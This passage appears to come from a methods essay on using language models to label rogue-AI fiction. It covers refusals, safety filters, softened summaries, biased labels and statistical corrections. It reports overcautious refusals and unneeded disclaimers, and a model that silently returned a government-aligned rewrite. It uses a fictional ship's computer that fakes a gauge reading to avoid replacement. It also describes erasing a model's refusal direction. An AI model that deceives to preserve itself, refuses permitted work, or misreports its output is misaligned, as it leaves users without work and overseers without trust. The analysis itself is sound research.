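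Wuhrmann and colleagues also used the summaries to check how refusals and disclaimers related to severity across all 648 passages. These replies clustered among the most severe passages and became rare after roughly the first hundred, much like the refusals to rewrite hateful posts. The percentages in the table therefore describe extreme material rather than ordinary text, and the team warns against reading them as the failure rates a court would see in daily use.

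Rates of refusals and disclaimers varied widely by language. Llama refused 13.6% of the translations into French but only 1.9% of those into German. Gemma added disclaimers to 41.2% of its translations into English, about twice its rate for Italian. Llama and GPT-OSS also refused more often when the instruction was in the language of the passage than when it was in the language of the requested translation or summary. A researcher comparing rogue-AI stories from several countries could therefore mistake differences in how the model handles each language for differences between the stories.

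Some of the variation came from randomness in how the models generated replies, so the same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time. Across the five models, 81.1% of prompts never produced a refusal or disclaimer in three attempts, 12.9% did so once or twice, and 6.0% did so every time. Wuhrmann and colleagues attribute 27% of the total variation to this randomness. A second attempt would therefore recover some missing labels, but a smaller group of passages would probably fail every time. The team also reduced refusals by changing the prompt and by changing the model itself.

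### Questions about restricted books

Models seem quite willing to discuss controversial fiction when the prompt doesn't include the text. Yu, Knox and Wang (2026), in *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books*, chose 200 books that people had formally asked American schools or libraries to remove or restrict, including *Lolita*, *Beloved* and *1984*. They matched these with 200 books with no such record and asked six commercial models 17 questions about each book. Only 30 of the 40,800 replies (0.07%) were refusals, and 27 of those concerned books in the first group.

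Warnings were much more common, appearing in 44.6% of replies about restricted books and 33.3% of replies about the others. Models may well have shifted from refusing such questions to warning instead, as the paper's subtitle, "From Refusal to Warning", suggests. But the team can't confirm this from their data, because they collected every reply in February 2026 and had no earlier results for comparison.

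The warning rates are also uncertain, because the team counted warnings by searching for words such as "explicit" and "mature content". One prompt asked the model to explain, for a library catalogue, why a book had been challenged, and a straightforward answer would often contain those words. That prompt produced the widest gap between restricted and unrestricted books, 19 percentage points, so some of the "warnings" were probably answers to the question.

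A similar problem affects the counts of sexual content. Replies mentioned it for 44.5% of the unrestricted books, though the team estimated that only about 5% of those books contain any. The keyword search presumably also counted replies saying that a book had no sexual content. Searching any labeller's replies for keywords could lead to the same mistake.

For labelling, the most important limitation is that the models received only a title and an author. The low refusal rate suggests that models rarely refuse because of a book's reputation, but it provides little evidence of how they respond when the prompt contains the book's most violent page. In the gun violence study, the models received the text itself, and its wording seemed to cause the failures.

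### Filters and plots about hacking or pathogens

The filters on commercial models target particular subjects, not dark material in general. Anthropic's documentation lists six models with such filters, which it calls safety classifiers, from the large Claude Fable 5.1 to the small Claude Haiku 5.5. A secondary summary on longform.social lists four categories for Fable 5: hacking, biology and chemistry with possible harmful uses, attempts to copy the model, and attempts to extract its hidden reasoning. It also cites an Anthropic figure that the safeguards act in fewer than 5% of sessions. Harmless work in these areas can also set off a filter, according to Spokes Wiki's *Claude API*, an unofficial copy of the documentation.

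Petrel's story should pass, since a false gauge reading and a torn air line have little to do with any of the four subjects. A story in which an AI breaks into a hospital's network or designs a virus is more likely to be refused or blocked. Stories in which an AI escapes through a computer network might therefore lose their labels, while those in which a robot strangles its maker would keep them. A count based on the remaining labels would then understate how common network escapes are.

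We don't know how often this would happen. The LALA result gives some reason for concern, because a philosophical passage containing "genome" is far more harmless than most pathogen thrillers. But the filter let through about 98% of that benchmark's prompts, and novelists rarely put enough technical detail in hacking scenes to help a hacker.

Anthropic suggests sending a blocked request to another Claude model, which can usually answer it. Its software can also do this automatically, for example by passing a request from Fable 5 to Claude Opus 4.8. This fills in missing labels, but if one model labels most of the corpus and another labels the hacking stories, any difference between the two groups may come from the models. Researchers should therefore record which model supplied each label.

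Other companies also block replies before the model can answer. In tests by Li and colleagues, this happened to 9.5% of requests to both Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.20, 3.0% of requests to Claude Opus 4.6, and none of the requests to the open-weight models tested, whose parameters anyone can download and run. These requests were deliberately harmful, so the rates for fiction should be much lower. The ranking may also differ for fiction, since a filter that blocks many requests on one subject can block few on another.

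### Why small, old models are a poor guide

Refusal rates seem to depend more on a developer's training choices than on a model's size. On the harmful requests used by Li and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B refused 91.5% and Qwen3 8B refused 68.0%. The larger models from the same two families, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, refused 77.0% and 63.0%. The two 8B models, which come from different developers, differed more than the small and large models within either family. Models ought to refuse these requests, so the high rates are not a fault.

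A model's release date does not reliably predict how often it refuses, either. GPT-5.3 refused 87.5% of the same requests, compared with 78.5% for the older GPT-4o. On the Swiss rulings, GPT-OSS (2025) refused more summaries than Llama 3.3 (2024), but Qwen3 (also 2025) refused none.

The high rates often involve older Llama models. Both models in the gun violence study belong to that family. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, the phrase search flagged replies from three models, but every confirmed refusal came from one of them, also an older Llama. Researchers like these models because they are free, well known and small enough to run on modest hardware, which is also useful for confidential interviews. As a result, many published figures on refusal describe a family of models from 2024 that refused unusually often, and someone choosing a labeller in December 2026 would probably pick a different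 model.

The model, text and task all changed between the 44% on the interviews and the 0% for Qwen3 on the rulings, so the drop can't be attributed to the model alone. Part of it clearly comes from the text and task, or from the size of the model, because Llama 3.3 70B refused only about 7% of the requests about rulings. No study has run the 2024 models and current ones on the same dark fiction.

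Current models can still mishandle literature. When Foster and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol a version of Hamlet's soliloquy rewritten in the style of a chatbot, the model treated the passage as a possible sign of suicidal intent and offered crisis advice. A phrase search might have missed this reply because the model did not exactly refuse. It treated a fictional speaker's words as the user's, and it could make a similar error with a first-person story about a machine that fears being switched off.

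An old open model can also mislead researchers about what kind of failure to expect. Llama running on a university's own computer has no company filter, and it writes out its refusals, often with a reason. A current commercial model may write hardly any refusals and still lose labels to a filter that reacts to a few technical words. A researcher who prepared only for written refusals would search the replies for apologies, find none, and conclude that no labels were missing. It is safer to test the chosen model on a few hundred of the actual stories, including the darkest ones and some with hacking or pathogen plots, and to save the status codes along with the text.

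## Labels that come back too mild or too harsh

Even when a model labels every passage, its labels can be consistently too mild or too harsh. The answers are in the right format, so the parser accepts them and the log looks normal. Researchers find these errors only by comparing the model's labels with gold labels, and many projects have few of those.

### How a mild summary hides a lie

Labelling whole novels is expensive, so a project might have one model summarise each chapter and another label the summaries. Suppose the first model turns the Petrel passage into this:

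> Petrel, a ship's computer due for replacement, reports a possible coolant problem. A crew member goes to investigate and dies when her air line tears. The delay causes the ship to miss its docking window.

The summary is consistent with the story, but it leaves out that the coolant loop was fine and that Petrel knew this and had falsified the gauge. A careful labeller that saw only this summary would give the following labels.

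| Category | Gold label | Label from the summary | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Present | Absent | Petrel seems to report a problem in good faith |
| Self-preservation | Present | Absent | Nothing connects the report with the planned replacement |
| Power-seeking | Absent | Absent | Petrel gains nothing new |
| Harm | Present | Present | The report sends her there, and the definition covers unintended deaths |

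Two of the three harmful labels have disappeared, although the second model made no mistake. Anyone who checked its labels against the summaries would find them correct. Lack of space doesn't explain the omission either, because a summary of almost the same length could have kept the lie:

> Petrel, a ship's computer due for replacement, invents a coolant leak and fakes a gauge reading so that the ship will miss port. The crew member who goes to look dies when her air line tears.

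Models soften text without being asked to, even when they don't have to shorten it. For *What's Taboo for You?* (2025), Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues collected 23,347 English sentences from the web that contained slang, slurs and similar expressions. They asked GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase each one three times, without instructions about tone. The model openly refused only 232 of the 70,041 requests. Linguists sorted a sample of originals and paraphrases into four classes (polite, informal, derogatory and taboo) without knowing which were which. Only 15.6% of the taboo sentences stayed taboo after paraphrasing, and 58.9% of the derogatory ones became informal or polite.

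Noise in the linguists' ratings could explain some of that drop, since a sentence at the top of the scale can only stay there or fall. But noise would also push up the polite sentences at the bottom, and 87.1% of them stayed polite. Counting refusals would have missed nearly all of this softening.

News summaries show a similar shift in tone. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, collected 41,331 summaries of 13,777 American news articles from the AI features of three web browsers. Of the articles with a negative tone, 34.8% received a more neutral summary. The browsers' summaries reduced anger for 56.1% of the angry articles and added it for only 2.3% of the others. They reduced fear less often, for 21.2% of the fearful articles, and added it more often, for 11.7% of the rest. If the same is true of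 fiction, summaries may preserve a story's fear better than its anger.

These summaries were mostly accurate. On average, the article supported 82.8% of a summary's sentences and contradicted only 2.5%. But this check doesn't measure what a summary leaves out, so the mild summary of Petrel's story would probably pass.

News summaries normally have a neutral tone, even when people write them. Xia and colleagues compared the models' summaries with the articles but not with summaries written by people, so the study doesn't show that models soften the tone more than a journalist would. A paraphrase can also soften the tone without changing the plot, for example by replacing a slur with "individual" while still making clear who did what to whom. Neither study tested whether the model's version keeps a lie that appears in the original.

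Summaries do sometimes lose content. In *News is More than a Collection of Facts* (2025), experts faulted some news summaries for weakening or omitting an article's moral framing. One article presented two moral views of a judge's decision, but the summary gave adequate space to only one. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), researchers asked models to repeat a text. Some models instead offered a summary in "neutral" language, and others, most often GPT-5, offered a version without the problematic parts. Given a text about Taiwan, DeepSeek wrote one that reflected the Chinese government's position and didn't indicate that it had departed from the request. If one model summarises a story and a second labels the summary, the second would treat a substitute like that as the story.

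### Why softening is hard to measure

In their study of Swiss criminal rulings, Wuhrmann and colleagues tried to count softened replies as well as refusals and disclaimers. They told three judging models to mark a reply "sanitized" if it did the task but deliberately omitted or blurred explicit details, beyond the shortening the task required. The judges' agreement score was about 0.98 out of 1 for refusals, but only 0.40 for softened summaries and 0.05 for softened translations, so the team dropped softening as a measure.

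The low score for translations probably exaggerates how much the judges disagreed. They flagged very few translations as softened, and when cases are that rare, a few disagreements are enough to bring the score close to zero. The score for summaries reflects a more basic difficulty. Every summary leaves things out, and a judge has to decide whether a detail was omitted because it was unimportant or because it was too unpleasant. The mild summary of Petrel's story could be the result of either caution or carelessness.

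The judges' own training might contribute to the problem, since a model that softens text may also fail to notice softening. Ferrara and colleagues found some sign of this when they gave their linguists' task to six small open models. Paraphrasing moved taboo sentences down an average of 1.7 steps on the four-step scale according to the linguists' labels. The drop was only 0.6 steps in Qwen's labels and 0.7 in OLMo's, but it was 2.3 in Llama's, so the models didn't all err in the same direction. All six did poorly at the task, matching the linguists' labels for only 35% to 52% of sentences.

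A narrower question would probably be easier to score. For Petrel's story, a judge could check whether the summary mentions that the leak was false. But someone has to read the story first to know to ask this. If the budget allows, labelling the passages themselves avoids this problem, though the labels can still be consistently too mild or too harsh.

### Neutral labels for posts about the war in Ukraine

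Rogers and Zhang (2025), in *A bias towards neutrality?*, studied this kind of bias in more than 14,000 posts about the Russia–Ukraine war on Weibo, a Chinese social network, from February 2022 to July 2023. They had GPT-3.5 summarise each post's narrative in no more than 20 English words and label its stance as pro-Russian, pro-Ukrainian or neutral. GPT-3.5 labelled most posts as neutral. After reading the posts closely, Rogers and Zhang and other specialists changed many of those labels to pro-Russian.

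One post was about a man who left his wife and children for a Ukrainian refugee. GPT-3.5 labelled it neutral, but the specialists labelled it pro-Russian because they saw it as an attempt to stigmatise refugees.

Rogers and Zhang then gave the same posts and prompt to four open models. Rogers had tested these models' caution in an earlier study, using openings likely to provoke stereotypes, such as "why do older men". In that study, Llama-2 refused most often, followed by Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 and Falcon 7B. All four models labelled most of the Weibo posts as neutral, and the order was the same, with Llama-2 leaning towards neutral the most and Falcon 7B the least.

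This order is consistent with safety training producing the neutral labels, but the models' neutrality rates were close together while their refusal rates varied widely. If safety training were the main cause, Falcon, by far the least cautious model, should have been clearly less neutral than Llama. Two unrelated rankings of four models also have a 1 in 24 chance of matching exactly. And the models presumably differed in many other ways, including how well they read Chinese.

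The published examples suggest that some of the errors were simple misreadings. One post reported that Russian forces had captured a Ukrainian who insulted the mother of a dead Russian soldier. In Llama's summary, the forces captured the mother, and Llama labelled the post neutral. Falcon got the events right but labelled the post pro-Ukrainian, as it did the story about the refugee. A model can therefore choose "neutral" less often without being more accurate.

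Other posts used sarcasm and coded language. For example, critics of Russia mocked its army as the "veggie goose". The prompt explained several such terms, but no glossary can cover them all, and sarcasm often depends on tone. When a model misses the meaning, it has little basis for assigning the post to a side.

The instructions may also have caused some of the disagreement. They described neutral posts as factual updates that assign no blame. A report that Hungary had refused to support sanctions on Russian nuclear energy arguably fits that description, yet the specialists labelled it pro-Russian. The specialists were also correcting GPT-3.5's labels rather than labelling the posts from scratch, so their labels are less independent than gold labels should be.

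The outputs for one post do resemble the summary problem in Petrel's story. GPT-3.5 described the post as discussing "the trust of Russian people in Putin" and labelled it neutral. The four open models summarised it more definitely, and all labelled it pro-Russian. Three reported that 80% of Russians trusted Putin and that Russia had emerged stronger from the Wagner mutiny. GPT-3.5's vague summary may have led to its neutral label, but each model produced its summary and label in the same reply, so it is hard to tell which shaped the other.

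Fiction can mislead a labeller much as sarcasm can. "Pressure is falling in section four" looks like a sincere warning unless the reader remembers the passage's first sentence. A labeller that loses track of that sentence will mark deception as absent, even if it has had little safety training.

### Leniency, overcorrection and neutrality

*Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026) provides firmer numbers because the posts already had gold labels. The study tested three open 7-billion-parameter models (Zephyr, Mistral and Qwen2.5) on six tweet-labelling tasks. The table shows the results with a plain prompt for the two tasks that have a harmful category. Three other prompts changed the rates but did not reliably fix the errors.

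| Task | Model | False benign rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | Zephyr | 72.9% | 3.1% |
| Offensive language | Mistral | 31.2% | 16.5% |
| Offensive language | Qwen2.5 | 26.3% | 18.1% |
| Hate speech | Zephyr | 31.6% | 23.9% |
| Hate speech | Mistral | 5.1% | 60.4% |
| Hate speech | Qwen2.5 | 6.5% | 53.3% |

Zephyr missed nearly three quarters of the offensive tweets and wrongly flagged very few others, a pattern Kotte calls leniency bias. Mistral and Qwen2.5 had the opposite problem with hate speech, which Kotte calls overcorrection. They caught almost all the hateful tweets but also flagged more than half of the rest. Mistral labeled 75.2% of the tweets in this sample as hateful, when 43% actually were.

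The direction of the errors depended on the task as well as the model. Mistral and Qwen2.5 overcorrected on hate speech, but on offensive language their false benign rates were higher than their false alarm rates. A researcher who finds Mistral too harsh on hate speech therefore cannot assume that it will also be too harsh on deception or harm in fiction.

The third pattern, neutrality bias, appeared when the models labelled the stance of 280 tweets about abortion as "against", "in favour" or "none". The gold label was "against" for 67.5% of the tweets. Zephyr gave that label to only 27.9%, and Mistral and Qwen2.5 each gave it to 43.9%. All three used "none" too often. Anyone relying on these models would have wrongly concluded that opponents of abortion were a minority in the sample.

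Kotte interprets these patterns as forms of social desirability bias, a tendency to give the answer that seems most acceptable rather than the most accurate one. This could explain both leniency and overcorrection, since one model might avoid a harsh label while another overuses it so as not to seem permissive. But an explanation that fits errors in either direction is hard to test. A simpler possible explanation for the errors on the abortion tweets is that small models miss opposition that is only implied, through a prayer or a slogan. The study did not systematically examine individual tweets, so it is unclear whether the models missed the implication or avoided the label.

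Missed irony is a less convincing explanation for Zephyr's leniency. Zephyr recognised ironic tweets best of the three models, scoring 0.80 out of 1 compared with Mistral's 0.62, yet it missed far more of the offensive tweets.

The next table shows how each pattern might affect the labels for Petrel's story if the labeller could also answer "unclear". The labels are hypothetical because nobody has run these models on the passage.

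| Category | Gold label | Leniency | Overcorrection | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Present | Present | Present | Present |
| Self-preservation | Present | Absent | Present | Unclear |
| Power-seeking | Absent | Absent | Present | Absent |
| Harm | Present | Absent | Present | Unclear |

A lenient labeller might acknowledge the obvious lie but excuse Brandt's death and overlook why Petrel wanted a delay. A labeller with a neutrality bias could reasonably answer "unclear", because the passage never states Petrel's motive outright. Kotte's results don't show which answer that labeller would choose if "unclear" were not an option.

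The overcorrecting labeller gets three of the four labels right here. It would do well on any test of mainly dark stories, because "present" would usually be the correct answer. Its errors would show up on gentler stories, such as one in which a ship's computer reports a real leak and everyone gets home safely. A set of gold labels therefore needs gentler stories too, even if the project is mainly about machines that kill.

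### When opposite errors cancel

Zephyr labelled 215 of the 500 tweets (43.0%) as hateful, the same number as in the gold labels, but 136 of its labels were wrong. The totals matched because it missed 68 hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 68 of the other 285.

Errors cancel like this whenever the number of missed items equals the number of false alarms:

prevalence × false benign rate = (1 − prevalence) × false alarm rate

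For Zephyr, both sides come to about 0.136, or 68 tweets out of 500. The match depends on how many hateful tweets the sample contains. With fewer hateful tweets and the same error rates, Zephyr's total would have been too high.

A researcher who checked only the totals and the overall score would have had good reason to trust Zephyr, which scored highest of the three models on this task (0.72 out of 1). Kotte recommends measuring the two error rates separately on a small sample with gold labels, and suggests that even 50 to 100 examples can reveal a serious problem.

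Labelling errors that cancel out do no harm when a project needs only one total for one corpus, though they can't be relied on to cancel. They matter a great deal when someone uses the individual labels. A developer who used a labeller this inaccurate to remove rogue-AI stories from training data would catch only 68% of them, well short of the roughly 90% that filtering is thought to need. The developer would also discard one harmless story for every harmful one left in. Conditional pretraining would have a similar problem, because many stories marked "good" would be bad and vice versa.

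Labelling errors can also distort comparisons. Suppose a labeller misses deception mostly in literary novels, where the author implies it, and wrongly reports it mostly in pulp adventures. The errors could cancel out, leaving the corpus total right but the difference between the two genres badly wrong.

### How much of this is safety training?

Researchers have suspected since at least 2023 that safety training affects how models judge dark stories. In *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*, Chiang and Lee (2023) had ChatGPT rate 400 short stories, half written by people and half by an older language model. They noticed that it tended to give violent or impolite stories low ratings for likability, and thought this was probably because of its training to give safe replies. They mentioned this only in passing and gave no separate figures for violent stories. ChatGPT's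 average likability ratings were also at least a point lower than English teachers' on a five-point scale, for both groups of stories. Likability has no correct answer, unlike whether a character dies, and the remark is not evidence about labelling errors in current models.

Kotte acknowledges that the study cannot establish whether safety training made the models lenient or harsh. The three models had different base models, post-training methods and post-training data, and any of these could explain why one was lenient and another harsh. Kotte describes Zephyr as heavily trained on preferences between answers. But people may prefer an answer because it is helpful, so we can't infer from this description how much safety training Zephyr had.

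A word as ordinary as "you" can trigger a harsh label. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, compared models with human raters on 1.25 million comments posted under news articles. The raters labeled 7.6% of the comments toxic, and Claude Haiku 5.5 labeled 22% toxic. Many of the extra comments contained "you". Among comments that the raters considered non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those with no second-person words and 51% of those with four or more. The corresponding figures for a single human rater were 6% and 10%. Haiku flagged "I recommend you also read this awesome article" as toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

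The researchers also adjusted seven models so that each flagged only as many comments as the raters had. Every model still flagged non-toxic comments with four or more second-person words at least 3.3 times as often as those with none, so a low threshold for calling something toxic doesn't fully explain the problem.

This error can create a false trend. Replies deep in a conversation contain "you" more often than the comments that start it. Toxicity rose by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply according to Haiku's labels, but fell slightly according to the raters' labels. When Yue and Vance rewrote "you" in the third person in a sample of the comments, about two thirds of the false rise disappeared.

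A model could have learned to associate "you" with harm from ordinary text, in which insults often address somebody, or from examples of abuse in its safety training. The rewriting experiment shows what triggers the error but not where it comes from. In fiction, villains and loyal robots both say "you" often, so dialogue might attract harmful labels whatever the characters are doing. This may not happen, though, because Haiku over-flagged "you" on Reddit, Gab and Wikipedia discussion pages but not in conversations between people and chatbots, which are arguably closer to a scene in which a crew talks to its computer.

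Labels can also go wrong because the model's idea of a category differs from the definition it is supposed to apply. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) compared nine models' own explanations of toxicity with the definitions behind six sets of labelled posts. One definition, for online gaming, covers any disruptive behaviour, while another, for hate speech, requires an attack on a group's identity. On a given set, models whose explanation was closer to the definition tended to label more accurately (a correlation of 0.41 after allowing for differences between the sets). Giving the models definitions or examples corrected only 34.8% of their initial errors. When given the wrong definition, the models changed their labels but reported being just as confident.

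In Petrel's story, power-seeking is the category most at risk from this. A model may have learned a looser definition than the written one, counting any resistance to shutdown as a grab for power, and would then mark power-seeking as present. The label would come from that looser definition, although it would look like overcorrection.

Something similar may have happened in Sermanet and colleagues' study of science fiction, where "Deceptive" was one of the more common tags for bad decisions, at 12.0%. One example is from Marie Lu's novel *Warcross*, in which Zero takes over a gaming championship. The stated reason for the tag is that Zero manipulates the games and players to demonstrate his power. Under the definitions used for Petrel, that sounds more like power-seeking than deception. If so, the tag would inflate a count of lies without changing a count of harmful acts.

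To isolate the effect of safety training, researchers would have to change only that part of the model's training. Wuhrmann and colleagues came closest, in a small follow-up to their main study. They took Llama 3.3 70B and erased the direction in its activations that leads to refusal, which had little effect on most of its other abilities. A judging model flagged 12.3% of the original model's summaries of court rulings as softened, compared with 3.7% of the altered model's. When the researchers read some of the summaries, they found that the original model sometimes left out crucial details of an offence that the altered model kept.

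The exact size of that drop is doubtful because it relies on a single judge, on a question that the three judges disagreed about, and because the two models' summaries differed in length. Still, both versions had the same base model and training data, which rules out most rival explanations for Kotte's results. The comparison suggests that the mechanism behind refusals can also make a model leave things out of summaries it does write. The experiment did not test whether the mechanism also changes one-word labels, or in which direction.

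## From faulty labels to a wrong corpus figure, and how to correct it

When a labeller refuses a story, the parser finds no permitted answer in the reply and follows whatever rule its programmer wrote for that case. It may leave the story out, send it to the labeller again, or record "none". It can record "none" by accident, because a refusal and a story to which no category applies both produce an empty list of categories. Each rule leads to a different corpus total.

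### What researchers do with refusals

Many researchers drop refusals. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* dropped them before analysing how models edit posts on contested topics. On a set of tweets, eight of the nine models refused fewer than 2% of the requests, and GPT-OSS 20B refused 8.9%. This makes sense there, because a refused post has no edited version to study. But a refused story is still part of the corpus, and leaving it out can change the total.

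A small number of refusals can also remove a lot of data. *The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026) gave personality questionnaires to language models and treated refusals as missing answers. In one set of runs with a Llama model, 37 of 1,500 answers were refusals, but the study's rule for incomplete questionnaires excluded 5 of the 15 personality profiles. Similarly, a project that discards a novel whenever a few chapters lack labels could lose a far larger share of its novels than the share of labels refused.

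Other studies guess the missing label. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024) recorded unreadable replies as the negative category, so that every experimental setting covered the same texts. There were only 25 such replies, mostly for Polish texts, so the rule did little damage. *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Combat Online Hate* (2024) instead recorded a post as hate speech when it set off a model's safety guardrails, because the guardrail message mentioned hateful or offensive language.

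Trying again is safer than guessing, but the result may depend on the date and the settings. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 began refusing two questions about veterinary dilemmas between one round of data collection and the next. With a fixed budget for reasoning it refused none of 480 requests, but with two other settings it refused nearly all of them. A retry can therefore succeed for reasons unrelated to the story. Retries with the same settings will probably leave the darkest stories unlabelled, since some of the Swiss court rulings failed on every attempt.

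### Telling a refusal from an answer

All these rules assume that the researcher knows which replies are refusals. Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026), in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, tested this assumption on survey questions about values and politics in the Middle East and North Africa. They put the questions to 26 models and had another model pick out the refusals. Three people read 500 of these supposed refusals and found real answers in 136 (27.2%). An automatic check, which the team had compared with the human readers' judgments, flagged 36.5% of all 218,901 supposed refusals as doubtful.

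In some of these replies, the model said it had no survey data but gave an estimate. In others, it declined to give a personal opinion but supplied the requested number as an illustration. Sometimes it was told to answer as a resident of a particular country but answered as an AI assistant. A labeller might similarly write that it is uncomfortable with violence but would mark deception as present. The parser could use that label if nobody had already discarded the reply.

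These mistakes had a modest effect on the study's average. Models refused sensitive questions 7.3 percentage points more often than harmless ones before correction, and 6.2 points more often after. But for one small Arabic model, Fanar 1.9B, correction reduced the gap from 20.5 points to 1.9. Someone choosing a labeller on the uncorrected figures would have rejected that model for refusing too many sensitive questions, although most of its gap came from the mistakes.

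Detectors can also miss refusals. *PersonaHate* (2026) asked eight models to write hateful posts in the voice of invented people. After a keyword search removed the obvious refusals, a second check flagged another 8.6% of the outputs, ranging from 0.1% for Gemini to 14.0% for Claude. Some of the flagged outputs were completed posts with a disclaimer, which a labelling project would want to keep. Replies that decline one thing and offer another are especially hard to classify. In *RAW* (2026), which studied refusals in real conversations, a second judging model disagreed with the first on 82% of one group of supposed refusals.

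Even punctuation can distort a count of refusals. *Refusal Is Not Scored* gave models matched prompts about American and North Korean people with mental health conditions. In one of its two sets of prompts, a search for "can't" with a straight apostrophe missed 20 refusals that used a curly one. Without them, Llama 3.1 8B seemed to refuse the North Korean prompts 1.15 times as often as the American ones, when the correct figure was 1.76.

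Keyword searches sometimes work well. The one in *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) made no false detections in a check of 504 replies and found 98.5% of the real refusals. The researchers checked equal numbers of supposed refusals and supposed answers, which is worth copying because a purely random sample might contain hardly any refusals.

### How missing labels change the total

Suppose that a corpus contains stories about AIs, and that a share p of them are rogue-AI stories. The labeller refuses a share r1 of the rogue-AI stories and a share r0 of the others. It therefore answers p(1 − r1) of the corpus as rogue-AI stories and (1 − p)(1 − r0) as other stories. If the researcher drops the refusals, the share of rogue-AI stories among those that remain is:

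p(1 − r1) / [p(1 − r1) + (1 − p)(1 − r0)]

If the two refusal rates are equal, they cancel out and the result is p, so dropping refusals shrinks the sample but causes no bias. If the labeller refuses rogue-AI stories more often than other stories, the result is too low, however many stories the corpus contains.

Take 10,000 stories, with p = 40%, r1 = 30% and r0 = 5%. These rates are invented for illustration.

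| | Rogue-AI stories | Other stories | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the corpus | 4,000 | 6,000 | 10,000 |
| Refused | 1,200 | 300 | 1,500 |
| Answered | 2,800 | 5,700 | 8,500 |

If every label is correct and the researcher drops the refusals, the estimate is 2,800 out of 8,500, or 32.9%. If the parser stores the refusals as "none", the estimate is 2,800 out of 10,000, or 28%. If the researcher counts every refusal as harmful, the estimate is 4,300 out of 10,000, or 43%.

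A researcher who assumes nothing about the refused stories can say only that the true share lies between 28% and 43%. The range is 15 percentage points wide because the model refused 15% of the corpus. If the model refused only 1%, researchers could ignore the problem for most purposes, but they could say very little about the true share at 44%, the refusal rate that Zhu and colleagues found for interviews about gun violence.

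The refusal rates in this example are higher than those of many current models. If they were ten times lower, at 3% and 0.5%, dropping the refusals would give 39.4%, which is close enough to 40% for nearly any use. Wrong labels would then matter much more than missing ones.

### Adding wrong labels

Suppose the labeller also makes mistakes on the stories it answers, with a false benign rate of 25% and a false alarm rate of 5%. It correctly labels 2,100 of the 2,800 rogue-AI stories and wrongly labels 285 of the 5,700 others as rogue-AI stories. The estimate among answered stories is now 2,385 out of 8,500, or 28.1%. If the parser also stores refusals as "none", the estimate drops to just under 24%.

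The estimate was 28.0% with perfect labels and refusals stored as "none", and 28.1% with imperfect labels and refusals dropped. A researcher who saw only the total could not tell which case had produced it, and the two cases need different corrections.

Wrong labels don't always make the total too low. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the direction depends on how common the category is. The total comes out too high whenever the true share is below this value:

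false alarm rate / (false alarm rate + false benign rate)

For the labeller in the example, this is 0.05 / 0.30, or about 17%. At that share the errors cancel, as they happened to in Kotte's hate-speech sample. Rogue-AI stories are probably far rarer than that in a large web corpus. If they made up 1% of the documents, the same labeller would give a figure of 5.7%, nearly six times the true share, because false alarms from the other 99% would far outnumber the real cases. So a labeller that rates dark stories too mildly can still overestimate how many there are.

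### Repairing the estimate

Label errors can be undone if the researcher knows how common they are. Let s be the true share among the answered stories. The labeller marks s(1 − false benign rate) of them correctly as rogue-AI stories, and (1 − s)(false alarm rate) of them wrongly. Adding the two and solving for s gives:

s = (observed − false alarm rate) / (1 − false benign rate − false alarm rate)

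Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for estimating prevalence from imperfect tests. In the example, it gives (0.281 − 0.05) / 0.70 = 32.9%, the true share among the answered stories. This is still below 40% because the correction doesn't account for the 1,500 stories that the labeller refused.

Somebody has to read some of those. Suppose people hand-label a random 200 of the 1,500 refused stories and find that 160 of them (80%) are rogue-AI stories. The researcher then weights each part by its share of the corpus:

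0.85 × 32.9% + 0.15 × 80% = 40%

The 200 refused stories must be a random sample. If the readers began with the shortest or the least unpleasant ones, the 80% figure would be wrong.

The margin of error depends mostly on how well the researcher knows the two error rates, which also have to come from stories with gold labels. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected share. With o for the observed share, a for the false alarm rate and b for the false benign rate, it is approximately:

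[o(1 − o)/n + (1 − s)² a(1 − a)/m0 + s² b(1 − b)/m1] / (1 − a − b)²

Here n is the number of answered stories, and m0 and m1 are the numbers of benign and harmful stories in the gold sample. Suppose people label 400 randomly chosen answered stories and find that about 132 are rogue-AI stories. The corrected share among answered stories then has a 95% margin of error of plus or minus 4.5 points. Combining this share with the sample of refused stories gives a corpus estimate of 40%, plus or minus 3.9 points.

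Labelling more stories by machine would hardly narrow that margin, because nearly all of it comes from the gold sample. A gold sample of 100 would widen it to more than 7 points. The 50 to 100 examples that Kotte advises checking are good for discovering that a labeller has a problem, but too few for an accurate correction. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) similarly concluded that its 48 checked items per group were too few for a precise corrected figure.

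The same 600 hand labels would produce an estimate without any language model. Using them alone gives 40%, give or take 4.0 points. The 8,500 machine labels have therefore improved the total by almost nothing, at least with this correction. A different method gets more out of them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes a version of prediction-powered inference, which starts from the human labels and uses the model's to adjust for an unlucky sample:

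share in gold sample + λ × (model's share in all answered stories − model's share in gold sample)

If the labeller marks a smaller share of stories as harmful in the full set than in the gold sample, the gold sample probably contains too many dark stories, and the method lowers the estimate. The size of the adjustment depends on λ, which is larger when the labeller is more accurate. In the example, the method would reduce the margin for the whole corpus to about 2.9 points.

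The weakness of this method is that the gold sample has to resemble the corpus. Lee and colleagues show that its estimates can be biased when the two contain different shares of the category, for example because a researcher deliberately filled the gold sample with dark stories. The 1978 formula allows for that difference, but only if the labeller's error rates are the same in both places. With fiction, they could easily differ. A labeller might recognise deception in famous film plots and miss it in obscure novels, so error rates measured on the film plots would not apply to the novels.

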